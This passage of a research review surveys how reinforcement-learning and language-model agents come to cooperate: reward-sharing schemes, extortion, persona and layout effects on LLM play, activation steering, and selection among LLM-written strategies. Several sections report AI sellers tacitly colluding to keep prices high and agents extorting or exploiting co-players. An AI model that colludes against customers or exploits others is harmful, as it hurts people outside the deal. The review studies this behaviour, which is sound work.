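Wei and colleagues trained pairs of agents ten times in a version of Clean Up where half of all attempts to clean fail. With the combined preference, both agents cleaned regularly in nine of the ten runs, and the pair collected about 310 points per episode. Pairs trained on the plain average of their rewards (w = 1) collected about 180, and self-interested pairs about 120. In every run with these other pairs, one agent cleaned and the other ate the apples. The combined preference also did best in Harvest, but that comparison used a single random seed. Making the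 agents extremely altruistic undid the benefit in Clean Up, as rewards and work became much less equal.

All these agents receive one another's rewards as numbers, which rival companies would be unlikely to disclose. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) removes this requirement. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from what it sees and does. It then applies the same predictor to what another agent sees and does, to estimate what it would have earned in the other's place. Its preference uses this estimate instead of the other agent's actual reward.

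Mohamed and colleagues tested the method with five agents in Clean Up and seven in Commons Harvest, using eight training runs that they had not used to choose the settings. They measured total reward, the poorest agent's reward, and Nash welfare, which is roughly the geometric mean of the agents' rewards and is low if any agent gets almost nothing.

| Clean Up, five agents | Total reward | Nash welfare | Division of work |
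|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent agents that see others' rewards | 1,530 | 70 | Two agents do 96% of the cleaning |
| Inequality-averse agents that estimate them | about 1,350 | 270 | Each does about a fifth |

The inequality-averse agents, which lose reward for being ahead of or behind the others, also did better with estimates than with the true rewards. But the agents using estimates also had a forecast of each agent's later rewards. Without a forecast, an agent that has just eaten seems far ahead of one that is cleaning, although the cleaner will soon have apples too. The gain may come more from the forecast than from the estimates. When each agent saw only the area around it, the forecast became misleading and cooperation among these agents collapsed.

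In Commons Harvest, benevolent agents with estimated rewards collected twice as much as self-interested ones. Agents that saw the true rewards collected even more, but almost all of the extra apples went to one agent. The method also requires a lot of information, because each agent receives everything the others observe and do during training. In the main experiments, all agents value the same events equally. When two of the five agents in Clean Up valued apples twice as highly, estimated rewards still led to a more even division than true rewards, with a similar total.

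A preference for equality can cause fights when agents' opportunities differ. In *Fairness over Equality*, Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) had ten agents play Harvest, where five earned 1.5 per apple and the other five earned 0.5. A low earner that behaves exactly like a high earner falls behind, and it can narrow the gap by stopping the high earner from eating. The low earners aimed their beams at the high earners under a 45-degree target, and stopped moving under a penalty for inequality.

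Demir and colleagues instead compare agents by how well each is doing relative to its own best and worst results so far. The targeted attacks disappeared with this change and two others, one of which limits agents to information from nearby agents. An agent with plain concern for others (a positive w) would have no such reason to attack, because it gains nothing from a smaller gap.

*Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior* (Gao and Ventresca, 2026) places agents in a social network and lets each weigh the rewards of only certain neighbours. Changing which neighbours counted changed how aggressive agents were in Harvest and how much they cleaned in Clean Up.

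### Stances that adjust during training

Instead of choosing a stance in advance, a designer can let agents find one. Gemp, McKee and colleagues (2020), in *D3C*, have each agent learn how to divide its reward between itself and the others. The shares can't be negative and must add up to 1, so the group's total stays the same and no agent can become spiteful. In the version for reinforcement learning, each agent repeats these steps:

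1. It starts by keeping all its reward.
2. It changes its shares slightly at random and trains with the new shares for a random number of steps.
3. If its results after sharing got worse during the trial, it moves its shares in the opposite direction. Otherwise it makes no correction.

A penalty also discourages agents from giving much away. Gemp and colleagues derive the rule from the price of anarchy, the ratio of the agents' total loss in the worst equilibrium to their total loss in the best possible outcome. This ratio is usually impossible to calculate for a whole game, so they consider only strategies along the agents' next learning step. For these strategies, they can bound the ratio by a quantity that grows when an agent's results are getting worse. Reducing this quantity produces something like win-stay, lose-shift, since agents keep their shares the same while their results improve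 and change them when their results worsen.

An agent that shares its reward changes how others treat it, but not how it treats them. Suppose that in the example prisoner's dilemma (payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0), agent 1 passes 40% of its reward to agent 2, which shares nothing. Agent 2 then gives agent 1's payoff a weight of 0.4, enough to make it cooperate even when agent 1 defects. Agent 1 has no stake in agent 2's payoff, so it keeps defecting. It collects 5 and passes on 2, so the agents finish with 3 and 2 instead of the 1 each they would get without sharing. If both shared 40%, mutual cooperation would become an equilibrium.

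Gemp and colleagues report that D3C improved results for individual agents and the group in a prisoner's dilemma, a traffic network and several larger games. They guarantee only that sharing leaves the total unchanged, not that every agent will want to take part. The trial rule could also let a rival teach an agent to share more by hurting it whenever it tried to share less.

LASE, the method in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024), adjusts generosity separately for each co-player. An agent gives away part of its reward as gifts, with larger gifts for co-players it judges to be friendlier. It judges friendliness by comparing the value it expects after the co-player's actual move with the average over the moves the co-player might have made. In the example dilemma, an agent that cooperates gets 3 if the other player cooperates and 0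 if it defects. If the agent thought both equally likely, it would expect 1.5, so cooperation counts as 1.5 better than expected and defection as 1.5 worse. Adjusting gifts this way protects the agent better than fixed generosity would, but a co-player might still earn gifts by helping when that requires little sacrifice and defecting when the stakes are high.

In *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, Kim and Sycara (2025) point out that agents in Clean Up often split into cleaners and eaters, and the eaters give the cleaners some of their reward. This division looks fair if the gifts count, but the cleaners never collect apples. A gift benefits the cleaners' owners only if it corresponds to a real payment.

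Kim and Sycara adjust the agents' learning steps rather than their rewards. Each agent works out one step that would raise its own reward and another that would raise the group's average. If the two don't conflict, it combines them. If they do, an agent whose reward is below the average uses the step for its own reward, and one whose reward is above it uses the step for the group's. Before taking the chosen step, the agent removes the part that would reduce the other reward.

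Kim and Sycara prove that a small enough step of this kind lowers neither reward, and conclude that all agents improve together. But the proof covers only the effect of an agent's own step. Another agent's step can lower this agent's reward without lowering the group's average. A further result, that all agents' rewards eventually become equal, also assumes that conflicts recur for as long as a gap remains.

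### How mutual extortion can lead to cooperation

As the previous section showed, two players with fixed extortion strategies end up defecting against each other. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) finds that the result can be different if both players can also adapt.

Their agents play a prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds. In each round, each agent scores 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it scores 2 and the other loses 1. Each agent is a small neural network that reads the whole history of the match before every move, so it can adjust to its opponent during a match without any change to the network. This ability is called in-context learning. Training changes the network more slowly, over many matches.

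Weis and colleagues trained self-interested agents, with half of each agent's matches against another learning agent and half against an opponent that followed a fixed strategy with randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating. The agents weren't told which kind of opponent they faced. Under these conditions, they learned to cooperate with each other. When the researchers revealed the opponent's identity or removed the fixed opponents, the agents learned to defect.

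A series of experiments explains why:

- An agent trained only against the fixed strategies learned to identify its opponent during a match and switch to the best reply.
- The researchers then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, using its tendency to adapt to push it into cooperating on unfair terms.
- Finally, two extorters trained against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation during their matches, and further training strengthened the change until both cooperated.

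Uncertainty about the opponent forces agents to adapt during a match. An agent that knows whom it is facing has no need to adapt, so an extorter has nothing to exploit and nothing pushes the agents out of mutual defection. Cooperation comes from each agent's vulnerability to the other and does not require either agent to have a positive cooperation weight.

The last step was less reliable with a standard learning method than with the one Weis and colleagues designed, which predicts how a match will continue before choosing a move. With the standard method, pairs of extorters at first moved towards cooperation, but some later fell back into defection. The standard method also produced a more effective exploiter. It averaged about 1.25 points a round against its frozen opponent, more than it would have scored through mutual cooperation, while the extorter trained with the other method averaged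 about 0.9. All these experiments involve two players and a single game.

### Sellers that learn to keep prices high

Self-interested agents can also learn to cooperate at someone else's expense. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulates competing sellers that set prices by Q-learning. Each seller keeps a table of estimates of the long-run profit from each price it could charge, given the prices all sellers charged in the previous round. After each round, it moves the estimate for the price it chose towards the profit it just made plus the discounted value of the best next price, given the prices just charged. It usually charges the price with the highest estimate, but occasionally tries another at random.

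The sellers consistently learned to charge more than they would in a one-shot equilibrium, without communicating or being told to collude. When the researchers forced one seller to cut its price, its rival cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to high prices. The sellers had learned a punishment much like those that sustain cooperation in repeated games.

Later studies found that the result depends on how the sellers learn and whom they meet. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2022) compared sellers that learn only from the price they charged with sellers that also work out what every other price would have earned. The second kind set much more competitive prices. *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn, 2022) moved trained sellers to a new setting with unfamiliar rivals. Collusion broke down and the sellers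 returned to one-shot equilibrium play, because each had fitted its strategy too closely to its training partner. Limiting the strategies available to the sellers made collusion more robust. Simulated sellers also need a great many rounds to learn, so high prices in a simulation don't establish that shops' programs will collude, and field data on prices are needed to find out.

### Selfish newcomers

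A group that learns to cooperate while training together may still be easy for an outsider to exploit. Willis and colleagues tested this by mixing two fixed policies, one from agents trained without sharing and one from agents trained at the self-interest level. They ran every combination, from no cooperators to all cooperators, for 225 episodes each.

In Commons Harvest, before any sharing of rewards, an agent always earned more with the selfish policy, however many others cooperated, although each additional cooperator raised the group's total. A newcomer that stays outside the contract therefore profits at the group's expense, while one that signs it has to pass on about 70% of what it earns. Agents that depend on the contract for their income are most at risk. In one Clean Up run, an agent became a full-time cleaner that never picked an apple and got all its income from the others' shared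 rewards. The policies in the mixing test were frozen, so the test doesn't show whether cooperators that kept learning would have learned to defend themselves.

McKee and colleagues' mixed populations contained agents that cared about others to different degrees, but all of them had trained together. Neither the main experiments with estimated rewards and unequal earnings nor Wei and colleagues' tests of altruism combined with fairness introduced a selfish agent after training. Wei and colleagues concede that their agents tend not to punish free riders. With a weight of about 2.3 on the other's payoff, such an agent would also cooperate with a player that always defects in the example dilemma.

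Weis and colleagues' agents had more practice with uncooperative opponents, since some of the random strategies they met in training mostly defected. The agents learned to defect against fixed opponents that didn't reward cooperation. The researchers also deliberately trained an exploiter, which succeeded against the agent that had met only fixed strategies. The experiment leaves open whether a new exploiter could also take advantage of the agents that had learned to cooperate with each other.

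## Setting the stance of a language model by instruction or steering

The agents in the previous section got their stances from rewards that researchers designed. The owner of a language-model agent rarely controls its training, but can use written instructions to adjust the disposition the developer gave the model. An owner with access to the model's internals can also adjust it by steering the model's activations.

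### Behaviour when nobody requests a stance

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) measured the default dispositions of 25 models from seven developers by having them play 38 games, and recorded 826,990 decisions. The models played against one another and against fixed strategies such as tit for tat. The prisoner's dilemma had the same payoffs as the example dilemma (5, 3, 1 and 0), and the models knew it would last ten rounds. Letters stood for the two options, so no model could cooperate merely because an option was called "cooperate".

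The models behaved similarly to one another in games of coordination and competition. Coordination scores ranged from 0.62 to 0.85, and an index of competitiveness ranged from 0.28 to 0.38. Cooperation varied far more, from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Model | Overall cooperation | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 99–100% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 86.9% | 0% |
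| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | below 2.7% | below 2.7% |

These rates don't translate into values of the cooperation weight w. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its opponent had defected. An agent with a fixed weight above 2/3 would cooperate in both cases. Claude's stance is closer to tit for tat, so its overall cooperation rate depends heavily on its opponent.

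The same copying habit may explain Claude's cooperation in the last round. A self-interested player has no reason to cooperate when no further round follows. Affonso suggests that some Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, but concedes that they may just not reason backwards from the end. However, a player with Claude's two response rates would also reach 57% cooperation in the last round if about 59% of its opponents had cooperated in the round before. Gemini 3 Pro did respond to the deadline, cooperating more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten. A trial that stopped one round early would have made it look much safer than it was.

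Cooperation rates vary widely among some providers' models, although Affonso calls the provider the main predictor of cooperation. Anthropic's four largest models cooperate between 69.0% and 71.5% of the time, but its two smaller ones do so about 40% of the time, and OpenAI's models range from 1.5% to 53.7%. Rates also change between versions. Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% to 28.5% and then 56.8% over three generations, while OpenAI's Mini models fell from 50.3% to 38.5% and then 6.3%. On these figures, upgrading from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would cut cooperation to about an eighth of its former level and nearly double defections, whereas Affonso says defections would increase 33-fold.

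How often a model cooperated in the dilemma also had no clear link to how much it demanded in bargaining. When models played one another, each demanded an average share of between 32% and 51%. If a single number set a model's concern for others in every situation, the more cooperative models should have demanded less.

### When the set-up asks for cooperation

The instructions in some experiments ask the model to take a stance, even though the experiments appear to measure its default. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) studied a version of the two-seller market and a game in which agents bid for a shared resource. Each bidder pays what it bid and receives a share of the resource proportional to its bid.

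Suppose the whole resource is worth 2 to each of two agents. In the Nash equilibrium, both bid 0.5 and finish with 0.5. If both bid 0.1, they still split the resource equally but finish with 0.9 each. Either could gain by raising its bid to about 0.35, which would give it 1.21 and leave the other with 0.35. Low bids are therefore a form of cooperation. Two agents with the same weight w would each bid (1 − w)/2, so a pair that bids 0.1 each behaves as if w were 0.8.

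Yao and colleagues ran the game with copies of Gemini Pro in separate sessions. Agents told to maximise only their current-round profit moved to the Nash equilibrium. In three successive ten-round trials with another prompt, two agents moved close to the highest joint payoff. In one of these trials, an agent bidding 0.1 against 0.2 kept its bid, reasoning that the other would probably lower its bid to match.

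The researchers conclude that language-model agents tend to cooperate when they have the opportunity. But their cooperative prompt explained that everyone would gain if all bids fell together, made low bids the goal, and advised agents to match low bids and punish exploitation. Agents told only to maximise their total over all rounds changed their actions slowly, and their final actions depended on their first moves. The experiment is good evidence that Gemini can carry out a conditional strategy without talking to its partner, but it tells us little about what Gemini does without being told to cooperate.

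Yao and colleagues also fitted a formula to the agents' behaviour. Each agent maximises its own payoff, plus a cooperation weight θ times its estimate of the others' payoffs, minus a penalty for acting differently from them. θ shrinks in proportion to the rounds remaining, drops sharply after a rival turns aggressive, and stays near zero when agents can see only the group's total. Agents who saw only totals did not approach the best joint outcome.

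The researchers built these rules from the agents' written reasoning and from the same runs that the rules describe, so the fit is not an independent test of the rules. The rules also seem to underestimate cooperation in the bidding game. Under them, θ could be at most about 0.5 halfway through ten rounds, which implies bids of 0.25, and the bids would keep rising towards 0.5. The reported trials instead ended near the joint optimum.

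The story around a game can also act as a request. *Same Game, Different Story* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs results from the published charts of an earlier experiment by Lorè and Heydari, which ran each combination of model, game and story 300 times. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 never cooperated when the story was a business meeting, but cooperated 98.7% of the time when the players were friends looking for a compromise. The same change of story raised cooperation from 3.3% to 91.3% for LLaMa-2 and from 8.7% to 32.3% for GPT-3.5.

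These models are long out of date, but newer ones raise the same question of whether a model should play differently when the story changes but the payoffs don't. Friends who want a compromise presumably care about each other, so a higher w is a reasonable reading of that story. Ignoring the story isn't good in itself either. GPT-3.5 changed its choices least between stories, but it cooperated only 19% of the time in the business version of a game where cooperating gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does.

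### Whether a persona works as a dial

Instructions would be a reliable way to set a model's stance if asking for more cooperation produced more of it, by a similar amount in similar situations. The Martian settlement experiment described earlier gave some grounds for optimism, since blunt traits moved copies of Gemini in the expected direction. However, *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) found cases where instructions had the opposite of the intended effect.

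Five models played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma against copies of themselves. The prompt presented the game as a criminal interrogation in which each player had to minimise its penalties. Each player received a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. A lone defector received 0 and a lone cooperator 10. One line of each agent's prompt described it as either cooperative or selfish, and neither agent saw the other's line. The researchers multiplied all the penalties by ten different factors, from 0.01 to 1,000, and wrote the prompts in five languages. They ran every combination of personas ten times in each condition, for a total of 10,000 games and 200,000 decisions.

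Multiplying every penalty by the same factor should not change the choices of an agent with a fixed w, because its own payoff and the other agent's change in proportion. At every scale, cooperating with a cooperator requires a weight of 1/4, and cooperating with a defector requires 2/3. Yet cooperation rates varied across the scales, from 27.4% to 91.0% for Grok 4.20, from 43.8% to 68.0% for GPT-5.4 Nano, and from 37.1% to 45.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

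The table shows the effect of the persona, measured as the cooperation rate of "cooperative" agents minus that of "selfish" ones, in percentage points.

| Model | No penalty above 1 | Larger penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −22.2 | +20.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −13.5 | +1.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −45.6 | +22.4 |
| Qwen3 235B | −91.1 | −67.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | −44.1 | −30.3 |

All five models cooperated more when told to be selfish if the penalties were small. Qwen and Grok also did so when the penalties were larger. Han and colleagues suggest four possible causes, which their design cannot separate: the story and persona, which do not grow with the penalties; the way models represent small decimals; the providers' training; and a distorted version of how people respond to stakes.

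A model could also produce the same reversal through a simpler mistake, by reading the penalties as rewards. The game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but the cooperative and selfish options would be swapped. The option that the researchers count as cooperation would earn 10 instead of 6 against one choice and 2 instead of 0 against the other, so a selfish agent should pick it. A model that made this mistake could follow its persona perfectly and still appear to do the opposite.

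The Chinese and Arabic prompts invite this mistake, because they describe the numbers as penalties but ask the agent to maximise its reward. Two of the five languages can account for at most 40 points, so Qwen's 91-point gap would require the same confusion, or another cause, in other languages too. Han and colleagues verified that the game scored choices correctly, but say this does not establish that the models understood the dilemma. If they did not, the experiment measures their grasp of the rules more than their concern for others, though an owner would have a problem either way.

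The agents also responded less to their partners than Claude Opus 4.6 did in Affonso's games. In all five models, an agent's own previous move predicted its next move better than its partner's did. A partner's cooperation made Qwen slightly less likely to cooperate. An instruction that starts such an agent on the wrong option may do lasting damage, because the partner's behaviour does little to correct it.

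### The same persona in a different layout

Two instructions that ask for the same thing may produce different stances. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote one persona as a short paragraph, a bulleted list and a table. Each version described a strategic player who wants to maximise its long-term payoff, looks for patterns to exploit in its opponent's behaviour, and stays competitive. Two copies of GPT-5.2, both given the same version of the persona, played ten rounds of the example dilemma, with 30 runs per version. Pairs given the bulleted list cooperated 76 percentage points less often than pairs given the paragraph.

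That comparison did not correct for the number of statistical tests. A follow-up, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), did, and reports almost the same gap, with 98.2% cooperation for the paragraph and 23.0% for the bullets. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 62 to 88 percentage points, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The table gives the largest difference, in percentage points, that each kind of change made to cooperation between two copies of a model. An asterisk marks differences that were not statistically significant.

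| Model | Layout of the persona | Description of the game | Format of the history |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.2 | 19.3 | 6.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.7 | 3.3 | 2.7* |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.0 | 9.0* | 13.8* |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.7 | 8.8 | 1.0* |

The paragraph and bulleted versions of the persona mean the same thing but are not worded identically. The paragraph begins by describing a participant "focused on maximizing your long-term payoff", while the first bullet directly orders the agent to maximise it. Part of the gap in cooperation may therefore come from the change of wording rather than the bullets. The distinction hardly matters to an agent's owner, because few people would expect either change to make a cooperative agent mostly uncooperative.

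It is also unclear which version GPT-5.2 followed more faithfully. In a repeated game, a player who wants to maximise its own total can have good reason to cooperate, and pairs given the persona as a paragraph earned about 1.5 points a round more than pairs given it as bullets. The bulleted version made the agents act more competitively but left them worse at maximising their own totals, which was the goal in its first line.

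Much of the gap arose from the interaction between the two agents. Switching from the paragraph to the bullets changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against four fixed opponents, including tit for tat and a player that always defects, but by 75 points when both players were copies with the same persona. When one copy defects, the other may retaliate and provoke the first again, so a small difference in willingness to cooperate can grow over ten rounds. Interaction also enlarged the effect for Claude and Gemini, but reduced it for DeepSeek. A developer who tests a prompt against scripted opponents may therefore misjudge its effect when both sides use it.

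### Prompts that move prices

Small changes of wording can also affect people outside the game. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) used language models as sellers in a simulated market like the one Calvano and colleagues used for Q-learning. The models received past prices and profits and set the next price. The researchers told them to maximise their own long-run profit and did not ask them to collude, but prices still rose above the competitive level.

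Fish and colleagues compared two prompts that differed in a few innocuous-looking phrases. The first included a caution against undermining profitability, and the second included a reminder that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but prices were lower with the second. Their analysis suggests that worries about starting a price war helped keep prices up.

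An agent that puts no weight on its rival's profit may still charge as much as one with a positive w, in order to avoid a price war. High prices alone therefore don't show which kind of agent a seller has deployed. The two would behave differently if the rival couldn't retaliate, because the first agent would then have reason to undercut. Neither prompt contains an instruction to collude, so a regulator would have to run the agents to discover the effect. The models tested were mainly versions of GPT-4, and the size of the effect may be quite different in current models.

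### Activation steering

A prompt influences a language model through text that the model must interpret, whereas activation steering changes the model's internal calculations directly. As the model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or piece of a word. Researchers look for a pattern in these numbers that accompanies the behaviour they want, and add it to the activations while the model runs.

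A common way to find the pattern uses pairs of examples that differ mainly in the behaviour. For altruism, one text in each pair might contain a generous answer to a question about dividing money, and the other a selfish answer to the same question. The researchers record the activations at a chosen layer, average them separately over the generous and selfish texts, and subtract:

v = average activation (generous) − average activation (selfish).

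The result, v, is a direction in the space of possible activations. When the model runs, the researchers replace each activation h at that layer with h + αv, where α sets the strength. Positive values of α push the model towards the generous examples, and negative values push it towards the selfish ones. If α is too large, the activations no longer resemble those that occurred in training, and the model's output degrades.

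In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), Rimsky and colleagues found directions in this way for several behaviours, including a willingness to coordinate with other AI systems. Adding them changed the model's answers even when it already had a written instruction, with little loss of general ability. In *Steering Prosocial AI Agents* (2025), Ma applied a related method to the dictator game, in which one player divides money and the other has no say. Ma extracted directions for features of the scenario, such as the gender of the model's character, and used them to change how those features related to the model's decisions.

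The dictator game is a useful test because the recipient never acts, so the model's choice cannot depend on what it expects the recipient to do. In a prisoner's dilemma, steering might raise cooperation by making the model care more about the other player or by changing what it expects that player to do. Two of the dilemmas analysed earlier can separate these effects. A steering direction that raised w would favour cooperation in both. One that made an agent with w = 0.5 more trusting would favour cooperation when the payoffs are 4, 3, 2 and 0, but not when they are 5, 3, 1 and 0.

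The model's own explanation is a poor substitute for such a test. If a steered model gives money away and writes that it did so out of fairness, it doesn't mention the vector the researchers added. The explanation may still be informative, since steering could change both the choice and the considerations the model weighs, but agreement between the explanation and the choice doesn't show that one caused the other.

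A researcher could measure how the steering strength α relates to the cooperation weight w, which is a different quantity, by offering the model a series of choices in which it gives up 1 point so that another player gains b points. If the model starts to accept when b reaches 4, its w is about 1/4. Repeating the series at different strengths would show how w changes with α. Steering would work as a dial if w rose steadily with α and the same α gave a similar w in other games and at other payoff scales. Han and colleagues' scaling test, which many personas failed, could also be applied to steering.

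Prompting and steering can fail in different ways when the aim is altruism. A model prompted to be "cooperative" has to work out what that means in the situation at hand, and if it misunderstands the game, it may do the opposite. A steering direction includes everything that differs between the two sets of examples used to compute it. If the generous answers are also longer or more polite, steering will make the model's answers longer or more polite too, and some of the apparent altruism may just be politeness.

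Prompts are better suited than steering to conditional stances. An owner can write "cooperate unless the other side cheats", but adding the same vector at every step pushes the model towards generosity even when a partner is exploiting it. An advantage of steering is that a rival's messages can't directly remove the vector, whereas written instructions sit in the same context as those messages. But steering requires access to the model's internals, which providers of closed models usually don't offer. A rival also can't see the vector, so steering alone can't provide the visible commitment that made some stances profitable in the two-seller markets.

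### Cooperating because the other agent seems similar

In the cases described so far, language models cooperated because of their training, their instructions or the responses they expected. A model might also cooperate because it believes that the other agent thinks as it does. Yao and colleagues' agents made a limited assumption of this kind when they didn't know their rivals' payoffs and supposed that these were like their own. An agent could go further and infer that a similar agent facing the same choice will make the same decision.

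Take a self-interested agent in the example dilemma. It believes that the other agent's choice will match its own with probability κ because they reason alike, and that otherwise the other will cooperate with probability q regardless. If it cooperates, it expects

3κ + 3q(1 − κ),

and if it defects, it expects

κ + (1 + 4q)(1 − κ).

Cooperation is better if κ is above (1 + q)/(3 + q), which rises from 1/3 when q is 0 to 1/2 when q is 1. The agent need not care about the other player. It maximises the same expression as an agent with Alger and Weibull's degree of morality κ, but does so because it treats its own choice as evidence of what the other will do.

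*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), by Meulemans and colleagues, develops a formal theory of such agents. The agents are part of the world they predict, not separate from it as in standard models, and they predict their own actions along with everything else. An agent that is unsure how it will act can therefore treat its own action as evidence about others that run similar algorithms. In an embedded equilibrium, each agent's action is best according to predictions that use this evidence, so mutual cooperation in a one-shot dilemma can be an embedded equilibrium, although it isn't a Nash equilibrium between self-interested agents.

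Critics object that this reasoning confuses evidence with influence. When two copies choose at the same moment in separate sessions, neither choice causes the other, so defection remains dominant. Defenders reply that if the same computation produces both choices, an agent can't sensibly assume the other's choice will stay the same while its own changes. Philosophers have long disputed this point. Experiments with language models can test whether models behave as if they reasoned this way, but can't settle which side is right.

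Existing experiments give the idea limited support. Ye and colleagues told each agent in a pair that the other was also a model with the same prompt framing, which should encourage it to infer that the two are similar. Yet GPT-5.2's cooperation collapsed when bullets replaced the paragraph, although the statement about the other agent was the same. Knowing that the other player was similar was not enough to sustain cooperation. Han and colleagues' models also played copies of themselves, and Grok's cooperation still varied by more than 60 points with the size of the penalties.

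If a change of layout can alter behaviour this much, sharing a model is poor evidence that two agents will make the same choice. An agent given the persona as a paragraph might cooperate with a copy that was given it as bullet points and usually defects. The whole systems would have to be similar, including their prompts, and an agent can seldom inspect its partner's prompt.

If similarity matters only as evidence of what a partner will choose, an agent should cooperate as much with a stranger whose choices reliably match its own as with a copy of itself. Equal cooperation would count against a special preference for copies, but it would leave other explanations open. Over several rounds, a partner that tends to match the agent's moves is hard to distinguish from one that plays tit for tat, and an agent has reason to cooperate with a tit-for-tat player because that player will cooperate in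 return in the next round. Even in a single round, a description of a well-matched partner might simply make the model friendlier.

A one-shot game in which the agent is told how often the players' choices match would provide a cleaner test. In the example dilemma, suppose the stranger's choice matches the agent's with probability m, whichever option the agent picks. Cooperating is then worth 3m and defecting 5 − 4m, so an agent that treats its choice as evidence of the stranger's should switch to cooperation when m passes 5/7, or about 71%. With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, it should switch at 80%. A model merely responding to friendly language would have no reason to switch at those points.

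## Groups of language-model agents: selection, exploitation and influence

An owner choosing an agent's prompt can see how other owners' agents are doing and copy the successful ones. If many owners do this, the stances that earn well will spread, as in the evolutionary models described earlier. Language-model agents can also talk, so one agent may change another's stance by argument.

### Copying success in pairs

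Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write whole strategies for the example dilemma (payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0) instead of choosing one move at a time. For each model and style of prompt, they collected 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies and had GPT-4o turn them into programs. Each match lasted 1,000 rounds. The table gives the average points per round for the strategies GPT-4o wrote from the plainest prompt.

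| Player | Against aggressive | Against cooperative |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 1.81 | 2.09 |
| Cooperative | 1.55 | 3.00 |

Neutral strategies played almost exactly like cooperative ones. Aggression works better against aggressive opponents and cooperation works better against cooperative ones, so the result of selection should depend on which type is more common at the start.

The researchers simulated selection in populations of 12. Every player meets every other, using a randomly drawn strategy of its type in each match. The simulation then picks one player, with probability proportional to its total points, and replaces another random player with a copy of it. It repeats this until only one type remains. If stance made no difference, each type's chance of taking over would equal its starting share of the population.

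Aggressive players usually took over less often than chance would predict. When the three types started in equal numbers, aggression took over in 4% to 19% of runs, depending on the model and prompt, compared with 33% by chance. When eight of the 12 players started as aggressive, it took over in 35% to 66% of runs, compared with 67% by chance.

The 66% comes from GPT-4o with the plainest prompt and follows from the payoffs above. With eight aggressive players, two cooperative and two neutral, a player of any type earns about 21.4 points a round, summed over its 11 opponents, so selection favours no type. It favours cooperation if there are fewer aggressive players and aggression if there are more.

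With another prompt, the models criticised and rewrote their own strategies. GPT-4o's aggressive strategies then earned more, and Willis and colleagues warn that such prompts could make aggression more viable. But these strategies earned more because they cooperated more. A pair of them now earned 2.20 each instead of 1.81. Takeovers from the aggressive start fell from 66% to 49% for GPT-4o but rose from 36% to 50% for Claude.

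Errors also helped aggressive players. When each move had a 10% chance of flipping, they took over from an equal start more often with every model and prompt, in 15% to 37% of runs. The researchers suggest this happens because a victim can no longer tell an attack from an accident.

### Selfish agents in larger groups

Retaliation is harder to aim in a crowd. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used newer models to write strategies for games in which agents see only how many others cooperated in the last round. The prompts called for a collective stance, with words such as "altruistic" or "prosocial", or a selfish one. Each of the three games lasts 20 rounds:

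- In the public goods game, contributions double and everyone gets an equal share.
- In the collective risk game, everyone gets 2 if at least half the group contributes, and anyone who doesn't contribute keeps 1.
- In the common pool game, agents harvest lightly or heavily from a stock that regrows.

The researchers then simulated 512 users, each with a model and a stance. In every generation, the users' agents play in groups of 4 or 64. Each user then compares results with another user picked at random, and is more likely to copy that user's model and stance if that user did better. Selection is weak, since with scores on a scale from 0 to 1, a user copies someone who scored 0.1 higher 52% of the time and someone who scored 0.1 lower 48% of the time.

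The table shows the populations near the end of 2,000 generations. Welfare runs from 0% for the worst possible total to 100% for the best.

| Game | Group size | Collective agents | Welfare | Most common type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 40% | 65% | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, selfish (27%) |
| Public goods | 64 | 11% | 4% | GPT-5.4 Mini, selfish (65%) |
| Collective risk | 4 | 18% | 57% | GPT-5.4 Mini, selfish (38%) |
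| Collective risk | 64 | 9% | 23% | GPT-5.4 Mini, selfish (80%) |
| Common pool | 4 | 56% | 91% | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, collective (43%) |
| Common pool | 64 | 19% | 15% | Claude Haiku 4.5, selfish (38%) |

Selfish agents dominated every game with groups of 64. The 23% score in the collective risk game is no better than the results in the other games, because a group of 64 in which nobody ever contributes would score 24%.

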